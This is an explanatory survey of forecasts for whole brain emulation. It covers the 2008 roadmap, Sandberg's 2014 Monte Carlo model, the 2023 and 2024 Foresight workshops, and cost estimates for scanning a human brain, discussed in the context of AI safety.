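# Could whole brain emulation arrive before transformative AI? The 2023 Foresight workshop and the evidence since

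## What is whole brain emulation, and when did earlier roadmaps expect it?

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record its neurons and the connections between them, then build and run a computer model of them, which should behave as the brain did. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists mapped in 1986.

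Interest in when emulation might arrive comes largely from AI safety. An emulated human would be software that thinks like a person, so some researchers hope to have such minds before AI systems with unfamiliar goals overtake human abilities. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, gathered about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up the work enough for emulation to come first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records the meeting. The answer depends on the dates forecast for emulation and for AI, and on which milestone each date refers to.

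### Emulation, simulation and language models

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator reproduces the low-level workings of one machine on another. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

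Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. In their notation, a brain in state x(t) with input I moves to its next state by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of O for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could meet this standard strictly, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny errors in the starting state would grow until the model and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original might have done whatever the emulation does.

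A language model counts as a simulation rather than an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on one person's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares today's large language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

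### Scanning, translating and running

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three tasks, the first of which is scanning the brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a count of 170 trillion synapses. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, are 50 nanometres across or less. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap mostly agreed that a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

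No known instrument can image an intact brain at that resolution. According to the 2026 memo, functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, which is thousands of times too coarse, and two-photon microscopy resolves about one micrometre but only to a depth of a millimetre. Light scatters in tissue, and an MRI signal weakens as the measured volume shrinks. X-rays strong enough to show 50-nanometre detail damage living cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered swarms of nanomachines that would transmit data from inside a living brain, but thought the prospects were poor. The remaining option is to scan a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one. This destroys the brain, so it can't be scanned again.

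The second task is to turn those images into a working model. Software aligns the sections, traces each neuron's branches through them, finds the synapses and sorts the neurons into types. It must then estimate numbers that the images show only indirectly, such as how strongly a synapse excites the neuron that receives its signal. The result is a database of parts and rules for how each part changes over time. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that nobody has to understand how intelligence arises from these parts, provided the parts and the local rules are right. The rules must include plasticity, the changes in connections that let a brain learn and remember. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

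The third task, running the model, requires memory to hold the state of every part, processors to update it, and fast links between the processors. The emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these take far less computation than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second.

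### A human brain or a particular person's

In forecasts, "human brain emulation" can mean two different things. A generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, but does not reproduce a particular person. A personal emulation resembles one individual's brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Researchers could build a generic emulation from data on many brains, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. A personal emulation requires a nearly complete scan of one brain. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, discussed below, is about personal emulation, while Sandberg and Bostrom's dates concern computing power and could apply to either kind.

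Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, while AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The pre-2023 forecasts in this section give dates for emulation but not for either kind of AI. Later sources mostly compare emulation with AGI. The Foresight workshop report and the 2026 memo both use that term, while the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* refers more loosely to general AI progress. AGI might exist for some years before the economy changed that much, so a date for AGI is, if anything, an early date for transformative AI, though narrower systems could conceivably transform the economy before AGI arrives.

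### The 2008 roadmap

The Future of Humanity Institute held its workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They set aside ethics and personal identity and asked what would have to exist before emulation became feasible. The answer depended largely on how closely a model must follow the biology. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from level 1, which represents thought as classic AI programs do, to level 11, which tracks quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements of level 8 or 9.

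For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the number of parts, the calculations per part and the number of updates per second. They then extended price trends to estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing power, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A floating-point operation is roughly a single calculation.

| Level | What the model tracks | Demand (FLOPS) | Earliest year, commodity computer trend | Earliest year, supercomputer trend |
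|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |

Computing per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years on the commodity trend and every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend. A billion-dollar project could make the dates about 19 years earlier on the commodity trend and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend, which puts level 5 at 2049 or 2022.

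The table shows why the roadmap has no single date. Between levels 4 and 6 the demand rises ten-million-fold, and the affordable year slips by 45 years on one trend and 25 on the other. Errors within a level matter much less, since a factor of ten costs only about five years. (There may be one in the table. The inputs for level 4 are 10^15 connections, ten operations each and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10^19.)

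Nobody knew which level of detail an emulation would need. A coarse model can work only where a system has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine detail underneath. A laser has scale separation, so one can predict its light without following every atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, a simple formula can stand in for each synapse's chemistry. If it has none at any level, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to find the right level by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels and checking which ones reproduced the original's function.

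They estimated that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough, but this rough estimate considered only computing power. They gave no comparable dates for scanning or neuroscience, which had few researchers and little commercial funding, and which they considered the hardest parts to forecast.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Six years later, Sandberg (2014) tried to include those missing parts in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model replaces each unknown with a random draw and repeats the calculation many times to produce a spread of answers. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios.

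Each scenario starts with a level of detail, which determines the computing demand and is drawn from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology with a spread of about one level. A computing budget is then drawn from between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely. Future computing prices come from fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. For example, with a demand of 10^22 FLOPS and a budget of $10 million, the hardware is ready in the year the curve reaches 10^15 FLOPS per dollar, if it ever does.

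Two more dates come from guesses about research. Serious work on brain-scale scanning begins at some point within 30 years. Scanning then succeeds after a further period, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. The neuroscience needed to interpret the scan starts from the same point but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is done:

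arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

The paper's often-quoted median of 2064 applies only to scenarios in which emulation eventually arrives, a condition people tend to omit when they repeat the figure. In those scenarios, emulation has a 25% chance of arriving before 2053, a 25% chance of arriving after 2080, and only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. Computing never becomes cheap enough in 20% of all scenarios, so the share of all scenarios that reach emulation by 2064 is closer to 40% than 50%. These estimates all assume that the brain is computable and that a scan can capture what matters, because Sandberg did not try to estimate the probability of either.

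Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Which one comes last affects how much warning the world would get. If it is hardware, emulations of smaller animals should appear years before human ones. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after long apparent stagnation, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies at once.

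The median is also sensitive to the choice of data and curve. With the older computing data that Sandberg used in earlier versions of the paper, it is 2059, and 51% of scenarios never succeed. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve in an earlier version because it has computing costs soon reaching a permanent floor, and found it just as odd that project budgets never grow. Hanson has a point about the scenarios that never succeed. But when Sandberg removed the floor by fitting a plain exponential, the change of curve alone delayed the median by half a century, to 2115, because the exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Sandberg called the inputs personal guesses and advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

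In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation that preserved a person's thoughts, feelings, memories and skills was plausible by 2063. They considered the development of minute probes for gathering data from neurons one of the two most uncertain factors.

### Which assumptions have aged

The supercomputer price trend has clearly not held. On that trend, $1 million would have bought 10^18 FLOPS in 2019. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that the 2026 memo uses as its unit, performs 67 trillion calculations per second on this kind of work. Reaching 10^18 would take about 15,000 H100s, and each would have to cost less than $70 to stay within $1 million.

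However, the estimated computing demand has fallen. The memo's reference figure for a real-time human emulation is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS, about 1/700 of the roadmap's level 5 estimate. That figure assumes five compartments per neuron, while Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about ten thousand. If the coarser model is good enough, which nobody has shown, emulation needs much less computing power than it seemed to in 2008.

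Memory now looks like a bigger obstacle than it did in 2014. Sandberg left storage out of that year's model because he expected it to become affordable many years before processing did. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the links between processors, ahead of raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains. Schons sees the central difficulty as getting enough biological data to set each neuron's parameters, rather than hardware. This view weakens the 2014 model's most prominent result, that computer hardware is the limiting factor in 56% of scenarios.

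In 2008, electron microscopy also looked like the only scanning method that could resolve individual synapses. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its fine structure, appeared in 2015, after both forecasts.

Neither forecast allows for AI that speeds up the research. Sandberg's distributions for scanning and neuroscience times are fixed, so they stay the same even if AI learns to trace neurons better than people can. Sandberg and Bostrom did mention AI in 2008 as a technology that might overtake emulation, but they thought emulation was easier to forecast because its goal was well defined and nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was.

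## What did the 2023 workshop report say about timing?

The hope behind the Oxfordshire workshop was that emulations would share human values because they are copied from human brains. If they arrived before AGI, they could help supervise AI systems and work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Foresight Institute says that for this strategy to work, AGI timelines must not be "ultra-short", a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not create other risks or ethical problems.

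The institute doesn't define "ultra-short" or "significantly", so it's hard to say which forecasts would meet the conditions. Participants also worried that faster emulation could create new problems, since brain research could speed up AI and people might mistreat conscious emulations.

The workshop report gives no collective estimate of when emulation will arrive, so any date credited to the workshop is one speaker's estimate. In an informal survey, the organisers asked how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years. They published no percentages, reporting only that answers varied and that respondents tended to consider short timelines plausible.

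### The speakers' figures

| Speaker | What the figure refers to | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McIntyre, Nectome | Uploading a human brain | Possible within five years |
| Robert McIntyre, Nectome | Scanning every synapse in a human brain | One year, for under $100 million |
| David Dalrymple, Oxford University | Time available before advanced AI | Ten years |
| Logan Collins, Washington University | Imaging a human brain with one X-ray beamline | About a year |
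| Lisa Thiergart, SERI MATS | Arrival of dangerous AI | Five years, cut from ten |
| Robin Hanson, Oxford University | Start of an age of cheap emulations | Perhaps "in the next century" |
| Jacob Cannell, Vast.ai | Cost at which emulation can compete | No more than AGI |

Only McIntyre and Hanson gave timelines for emulation itself. Dalrymple assumed advanced AI was ten years away and looked for an uploading method that might be ready by then. Collins's year covers only the imaging. McIntyre's five years for emulation and Thiergart's five years for AI both end in 2028, so even the fastest emulation anyone proposed would arrive at the same time as the AI Thiergart feared, not before it.

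Thiergart, who worked on AI alignment, based her shorter estimate on technical progress and on what she saw as inadequate safeguards in the leading AI companies' published strategies. She thought emulation might help with alignment. But she also thought that regulation and moral objections could slow emulation, and that the money for it might do more good elsewhere.

Hanson's date is less well supported, as the summary of his talk gives no technical grounds for it. He assumed affordable emulations and used supply and demand to work out what society would look like, with a transition lasting less than a decade. The phrase "the next century" could also mean either the next hundred years or the 2100s.

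Cannell argued that emulation has to compete with AGI on price, but he didn't give a date. He divided the cost of emulation into scanning, imaging and running, and compared the imaging cost with the cost of training an AGI. If emulated workers cost more than AGI, companies have little economic reason to build them. As AI gets cheaper, the price that emulation has to match falls. Cannell allowed for some expensive uploads as an upfront investment in making AGI behave well.

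### Could $100 million scan a human brain in a year?

McIntyre based the case for a five-year upload on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Since transformers had learned the structure of language, McIntyre thought they could also learn the structural "language" of the brain. The work would start with simpler brains and use a "fully differentiable pipeline", in which software could adjust every step between the scan and the finished model to reduce errors. To handle plasticity, McIntyre suggested transformers with an unlimited context window, meaning no limit on how much earlier material the model can take into account.

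Others at the workshop were less confident. Niccolò Zanichelli agreed that machine learning had transformed brain mapping but doubted that a static map, or recordings from implants, would allow a detailed reconstruction of a human brain. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on emulation, stressed the step after scanning, where the possible combinations of model parameters grow so fast that more data alone doesn't identify the right ones. More than halfway through McIntyre's five years, Carboncopies (2025) wrote that there was still no validated working model of any brain.

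The scanning claim is easier to check. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), Collins, Huffman and Koene, who all attended the workshop, later calculated how quickly $100 million of microscopes could scan a brain. The fastest suitable light-sheet microscope, which illuminates and photographs one thin plane of tissue at a time, images about 800 cubic millimetres of expanded tissue a month. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and expanding it 4.5-fold in each direction makes it 91 times larger, so one microscope would need about 11,400 years. At $300,000 each, $100 million buys 333 microscopes, which would finish in 34 years. The fastest electron microscopes, for the same money, would take 1,667 years.

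Finishing in one year with the light-sheet design would require about $3.4 billion worth of microscopes, 34 times McIntyre's whole budget. That estimate is optimistic, because nobody had yet used the microscope at that expansion, and there was no reliable way to cut expanded brains into pieces that fit under it. Storing the raw images would cost another $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, although compression might cut that to under $20 million. Collins and colleagues thought this route might make a human connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and their connections, feasible in 25 to 50 years, but they called that estimate highly uncertain.

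A mouse brain is about 2,400 times smaller than a human one. Schons now estimates that mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, so McIntyre's price looks more plausible for a mouse than for a human.

### Collins's X-ray plan

The calculation leaves out X-rays, which Collins and colleagues recommended exploring before anyone invested heavily in a human connectome. At the workshop, Collins proposed expanding the brain and imaging it at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays for researchers to use at stations called beamlines.

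The summary of the talk gives two incompatible times for imaging a human brain: about a year on one optimised beamline, and "just 10 seconds" at fourfold expansion. The ten-second figure can't be right for a whole brain. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, puts the speed of current synchrotron systems at up to about 0.5 cubic millimetres a minute, with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 300 nanometres across. A brain expanded fourfold takes up about 77 million cubic millimetres, which would take nearly 300 years to scan at that speed. A one-year scan would need a beamline about 300 times faster, and a ten-second scan would need one about 900 million times faster. In a comment after the workshop, Collins mentioned only "1 year imaging".

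Fourfold expansion is also too little to trace the thinnest nerve fibres. It reduces 300-nanometre voxels to an effective 75 nanometres, but tracing these fibres requires voxels of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, or somewhat longer ones if they are narrow enough. In the same comment, Collins revised the plan to 11-fold expansion, which gives effective voxels of 27 nanometres. But this expands the tissue to about 21 times the volume that fourfold expansion does, so a one-year scan would need about 6,000 times the current speed. Larger detectors might provide some of that increase.

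With a $20,000 grant from the Foresight Institute, Collins has since made the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. A contractor expanded pieces of mouse cortex 18-fold and stained them with gold to create X-ray contrast. During staining, the tissue shrank to about eightfold expansion, and the gold reached only its edge. A laboratory X-ray microscope showed cell bodies but none of the fibres between them, because too much gold had settled in the wrong places. The experiment didn't use a synchrotron, whose beam would destroy the gel unless researchers found a way to protect it, probably by freezing. Collins has shown that expanded tissue can produce the X-ray contrast the plan needs, but the one-year figure remains a projection.

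### What a wiring map leaves out

Two speakers argued that even a complete map of neurons and synapses would miss things an emulation needs. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, spoke about glia, the non-neuronal cells that he said make up 80% of cells in the cortex. Glia contribute to the brain's computation and change their structure over time, but nobody has good computational models of what they do.

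Barry Bentley of the Bioengineering Research Group presented evidence from the roundworm *C. elegans*. In recordings of the whole animal, only about 1% of correlations between two neurons' activity involved a synapse between them. This doesn't prove that the other 99% reflect communication outside synapses, since a third neuron can drive both. Bentley also presented more direct evidence from molecular studies of the worm, which found that most neurotransmitter receptors are not across a synapse from the cells that produce the neurotransmitter. Chemical signals therefore probably reach many of these receptors by other routes.

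If these signals matter to human behaviour, a scan has to record more than anatomy and a model has to include more than synapses. The one-year scans and the five-year upload allow for little of this extra work.

### What participants proposed to do

After the talks, working groups drew up eight projects and participants voted on them. The table lists the projects in order of votes. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it.

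| Project | Aim | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of scanning methods | Survey ways of imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins | $5,000–$50,000 | 4–6 months |
| Minimum emulation | Emulate a very simple set of neurons, then scale up | $550,000 to just under $1 million, plus building costs | Perhaps a year for a proof of concept |
| Brain-computer interfaces for AI alignment | Try many approaches in parallel | Under $1 million per experiment | Under 6 months for the first |
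| Neural pretty-printer | Turn artificial networks into realistic virtual tissue for testing scans | $750,000 | 6 months |
| Minimum viable upload search | Find the simplest organism or slice whose function researchers can recover from its structure | About $50,000 | 6 months |
| Lo-fi mouse uploads | Model a mouse from video and audio of its whole life, then check the model against a brain scan | About $10 million | None given |
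| Recovery from missing data | Damage artificial networks and try to restore their function | None given | 1–6 months or more |
| Holistic brain model | Include glia and signals outside synapses | $3 million for a first attempt | 50 years for a complete model |

The top three won $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The money went towards a meeting to write the survey, one person's time to write an experimental plan, and a chart of brain-computer interface technologies.

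None of the projects would have emulated a human. The most expensive would have cost a tenth of McIntyre's price for a scan, and the one that seriously accounted for glia was expected to take half a century. This shows how far the participants were from having a fast program ready to fund. It isn't strong evidence that such a program is impossible, because small first steps are normal in a young field.

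The Foresight Institute blames slow progress partly on money and partly on how science works. Funders prefer short-term goals, and universities often sideline risky projects, which makes it hard to recruit people. Emulation would probably need a large organisation with shared goals, run more like an engineering project than a normal laboratory. Many neuroscientists also regard emulation as science fiction. The Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European programme to simulate the human brain, made this worse by damaging the field's credibility.

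### The 2024 workshop and the missing roadmap

In May 2024 about sixty people met in Berkeley for a second Foresight workshop, and this time the working groups produced estimates. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that a high-fidelity human emulation would take ten years and $2 billion to $4 billion. These were "ballpark" figures, and agreement on them was not unanimous. A more detailed version allows about ten years to develop the imaging, processing and modelling, and about five to build the first emulation. Rao doesn't say whether these periods overlap, so the estimate could mean 2034 or 2039.

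One working group expected human connectome data in 5 to 15 years. Participants also listed the risk that the high-fidelity approach would take longer than short AGI timelines, which they put at 5 to 20 years.

A cheaper "lo-fi" approach would train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity, without mapping every synapse. The summary table gives seven years and $1 billion to $2 billion for a human, but the working group on this approach expected comprehensive human modelling to take up to 20 years. Such a model might be closer to what Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulation than an emulation, so building one early wouldn't necessarily mean achieving emulation early.

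Participants still expected a sufficiently faithful emulation to share human values. Maria Avramidou of Oxford University agreed that an emulation should start with human values, but warned that its values could drift. If emulations can copy themselves, natural selection will favour whichever values help them spread, and which values those are will depend on the environment people create for them.

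By then, the Foresight Institute was planning a $20 million program of grants and a grand prize, along with a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation. The program's budget was far larger than the 2023 prizes but 1% of the lowest cost estimate for a high-fidelity human emulation.

Participants in 2023 also planned a successor to the 2008 roadmap, which the institute expected to publish at the 2024 workshop. At that workshop, the group writing the new roadmap estimated that it needed a few more months. Earlier updates had also been delayed. Carboncopies once expected to finish one around the end of 2013, and Carboncopies (2019) announced preparations for another with the Future of Humanity Institute.

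Carboncopies is releasing the new roadmap in sections. By July 2026, it listed two as published, one on fidelity and one on microscopy, which is the comparison by Collins and colleagues. A section on philosophy and ethics was available as a preprint, and others were still to come. The 2024 plan for the roadmap included a chapter on the main approaches and their timelines, but no such chapter was on the list. Sandberg has called the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update he has seen.

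## What would a crash program have to do, and what would it cost?

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, brought a plan for a crash program to the 2023 workshop. That November he defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host. Dalrymple had called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". The host said it would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion. None of the participants broke that total down, but Dalrymple calculated that the microscopes would cost $120 billion.

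Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so the plan relies on predicting activity from structure. Researchers would grow organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, record their activity, and then preserve and scan them. They would train software to predict the recorded activity from the scans. Once the predictions were good enough, they would scan a whole preserved brain and use the software to turn that scan into a working model.

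Sandberg thought the project was most likely to fail in this loop between experiments, scans and models. When a model behaves differently from the living tissue, the fault could lie in the software, the scan, the recording or some process nobody measured. Researchers might keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fits the data. Organoids are a limited test because they have no behaviour to reproduce. With a worm, researchers could at least check whether the emulation retains foraging habits the original learned.

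### Why thought might depend only on membranes and synapses

Dalrymple argues that a scan can capture enough for emulation because thought is fast. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time a chemical can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further. Any other signal has to be electrical, and in brain tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane. Dalrymple concludes that thinking depends on what happens in membranes and synapses, so a scan could ignore most of the cell's other machinery, such as chemical marks on DNA and the networks that regulate genes.

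Dalrymple doesn't think the shapes of the membranes are enough, though. Proteins in the membrane turn incoming chemicals into electrical signals, shape those signals and trigger the release of more chemicals. He expects at least dozens of these proteins to differ in ways that matter, so a scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed throughout every neuron. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, which researchers could recognise from shape alone. Dalrymple doubts this because he thinks memories depend largely on the relative densities of receptors at synapses. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that one of its researchers similarly wants to add the chemical signature of each connection to the wiring diagram.

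Thiergart objected that glia also affect synapses and the speed at which neurons conduct signals. Dalrymple gave about a 70% chance that membrane proteins are a blocker and about a 30% chance that glia are. He added that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that the scan would include them anyway.

To measure the proteins, the plan needs protein barcoding, which means tagging many kinds of protein so they look different under a microscope. Technicians could stain expanded tissue with a few tags, image it, wash the tags out and repeat with new ones. Chemists could instead join several fluorescent molecules into a single multicoloured tag, although Dalrymple wasn't sure the chemistry would work.

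Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that used repeated staining to show more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, with successive images aligned to within 25 to 39 nanometres. That approaches the "dozens" Dalrymple had in mind, but only in a small sample. Staining a whole mouse brain this way would take orders of magnitude more throughput. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

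### Would an emulation without plasticity be useful?

The argument from speed works best for quick reactions. Commenters on the dialogue objected that the thinking people care about takes minutes or longer and may require plasticity. One pointed out that *C. elegans* stores some of what it learns in protein circuits inside its neurons, over several hours. A scan of a dead brain also shows each synapse at only one moment, so it can't directly reveal the rules by which synapses change.

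Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms and their implications for AI safety, argued that an emulation without plasticity would be of little use. He thought GPT-4, then the leading language model, could already combine existing knowledge about as well as a person, but it lacked the human ability to work on an unfamiliar problem for weeks and get better at it.

The host imagined uploading a gold medallist just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, with plasticity switched off, and guessed that the emulation would still do well in the exam. Byrnes had no strong view, but said that most of the figuring out had happened during months of practice. An emulated physicist who could not build on new ideas might know a lot of string theory and still be unable to write groundbreaking papers.

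Dalrymple largely accepted the technical point, replying that uploads made by any process he knew of "would probably be unable to learn or form memories". He thought that whether they would still reduce the risk from AI depended on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard problems into small pieces and solve each one separately. He was very uncertain about that. Even if plasticity were solved, he didn't expect uploading to save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing it. So the best-known cost estimate for a crash program, which is for his design, may not cover an emulation that can learn.

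### Byrnes's case for understanding the brain first

A day after the dialogue, Byrnes published *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). Dalrymple's approach is to model each neuron's inputs and outputs, connect the models and let human behaviour emerge. Byrnes thinks researchers will first have to work out what the brain's circuits are for and how they work.

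For example, some neurons release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised pulses during breastfeeding. Researchers took decades to reproduce these pulses in a model built from individual neurons, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they were looking for. Their 2008 model had to include chemicals that are released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and that spread outside synapses. People can also develop an aversion to a food they ate hours before it made them ill. The mechanism involves molecular changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste and last for up to eight hours. Someone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds of input would struggle to explain it.

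These cases matter because researchers can't tell from a failed simulation what is missing. If they know what a circuit does, they can judge whether a model of it can leave out, for example, gene activity. Otherwise, they have a model that doesn't match the data and no clear way to fix it.

A member of the workshop's "lo-fi" group replied that copying behaviour directly would avoid most of this biology. Another commenter doubted that anyone could verify such a copy, since it might match a person in every test and still behave differently in an untested situation.

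The best evidence on Dalrymple's side came later, from fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Philip Shiu and others used the connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons, each treated as a very simple unit. They fitted one number, the overall strength of synapses, and the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This suggests that wiring can explain a surprising amount of fast behaviour without a full account of each circuit. But the tests focused on feeding and grooming, and the model left out most chemical modulation, so the result doesn't rebut Byrnes's examples of slow changes.

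The disagreement doesn't affect the first big expense, because Byrnes also wants a human connectome with as much extra data as possible and regards collecting it as the hard, slow and costly part. But Byrnes's route has a safety problem, because people who understood the brain's learning algorithms could modify them to build a new kind of AGI. Byrnes expects this to happen within a couple of years of the first uploads unless the project stays secret.

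### How Dalrymple reached $120 billion

The host asked Dalrymple to show where the cost came from, and he did the sum during the dialogue:

- The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it 11 times in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
- A light-sheet microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the scan takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
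- Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

This is about 6 million scope-years, where a scope-year is one microscope running for one year. At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a square floor about 780 metres on each side. The $120 billion excludes research and operations.

Mass production could lower the price. If the cost of a microscope fell by 20% with each doubling of production, the last of the 600,000 would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. The real saving would probably be smaller, because manufacturers already make these microscopes and the $200,000 price reflects some of those doublings.

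Electron microscopes would not have been much cheaper. Dalrymple quoted Logan Collins's estimate that the scan would take 600,000 years on one $1 million microscope, so finishing in six years would take 100,000 microscopes, or $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 30,000 microscopes for ten years, or $30 billion at the same unit price. Neither scan would show most of the proteins Dalrymple wanted to measure.

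### When would X-rays be enough?

Dalrymple's cheaper option was to expand the brain and scan it with synchrotron X-rays. He started from 600 seconds per cubic millimetre and assumed research would make scanning ten times faster. Scanning 1.9 cubic metres would then take about 3,000 beamline-years. To finish in ten years, the project would need 300 beamlines, which at $10 million each would cost $3 billion.

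SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotron facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Dalrymple assumed the same speed, so it is no longer the boldest assumption. But SYNAPSE is mapping cells and long-range connections in ordinary tissue, and has no plans to resolve synapses. Other researchers have resolved individual synapses with X-rays, using frozen samples in radiation-resistant resin, but far too slowly for a whole brain.

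The larger problem is that X-rays can distinguish very few molecular tags. The $3 billion scan would suffice only if researchers could predict receptor densities from features X-rays do show, such as synapse size and neuron shape and location. To test this, they would have to measure proteins and shapes together in samples from every brain region, so this route also depends on protein barcoding. If the prediction worked, they could use the slow method on the samples and X-rays on the whole brain.

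Robert McIntyre's workshop figure of under $100 million for a scan is 30 times lower than the X-ray estimate and 1,200 times lower than the light-sheet one. But Dalrymple thought the $100 billion figure he had been quoting came from McIntyre and Michael Andregg. A mix-up between millions and billions in one of the two accounts would explain the gap, though McIntyre may have had different methods in mind.

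### The same scan with 2026 microscopes

A newer method, LICONN, has greatly reduced the estimate for light microscopes. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes expanding a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold, tracing even its finest axons, and labeling particular molecules in the same tissue. The piece measured just under a million cubic microns, less than a billionth of a human brain.

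Zanichelli and colleagues report that the scan took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres of original tissue a year, and a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. The drop from 6 million microscope-years comes mostly from faster imaging. LICONN imaged about 150,000 cubic microns of expanded tissue a second, 15 times Dalrymple's figure, but its greater expansion left almost three times as much volume to image.

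The 2026 memo's further reduction, to 16,000 scope-years, is hypothetical. It combines LICONN's tissue preparation with the speed of ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that records 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, the 16,000 ExA-SPIM systems needed to scan a brain in a year would cost up to $4 billion.

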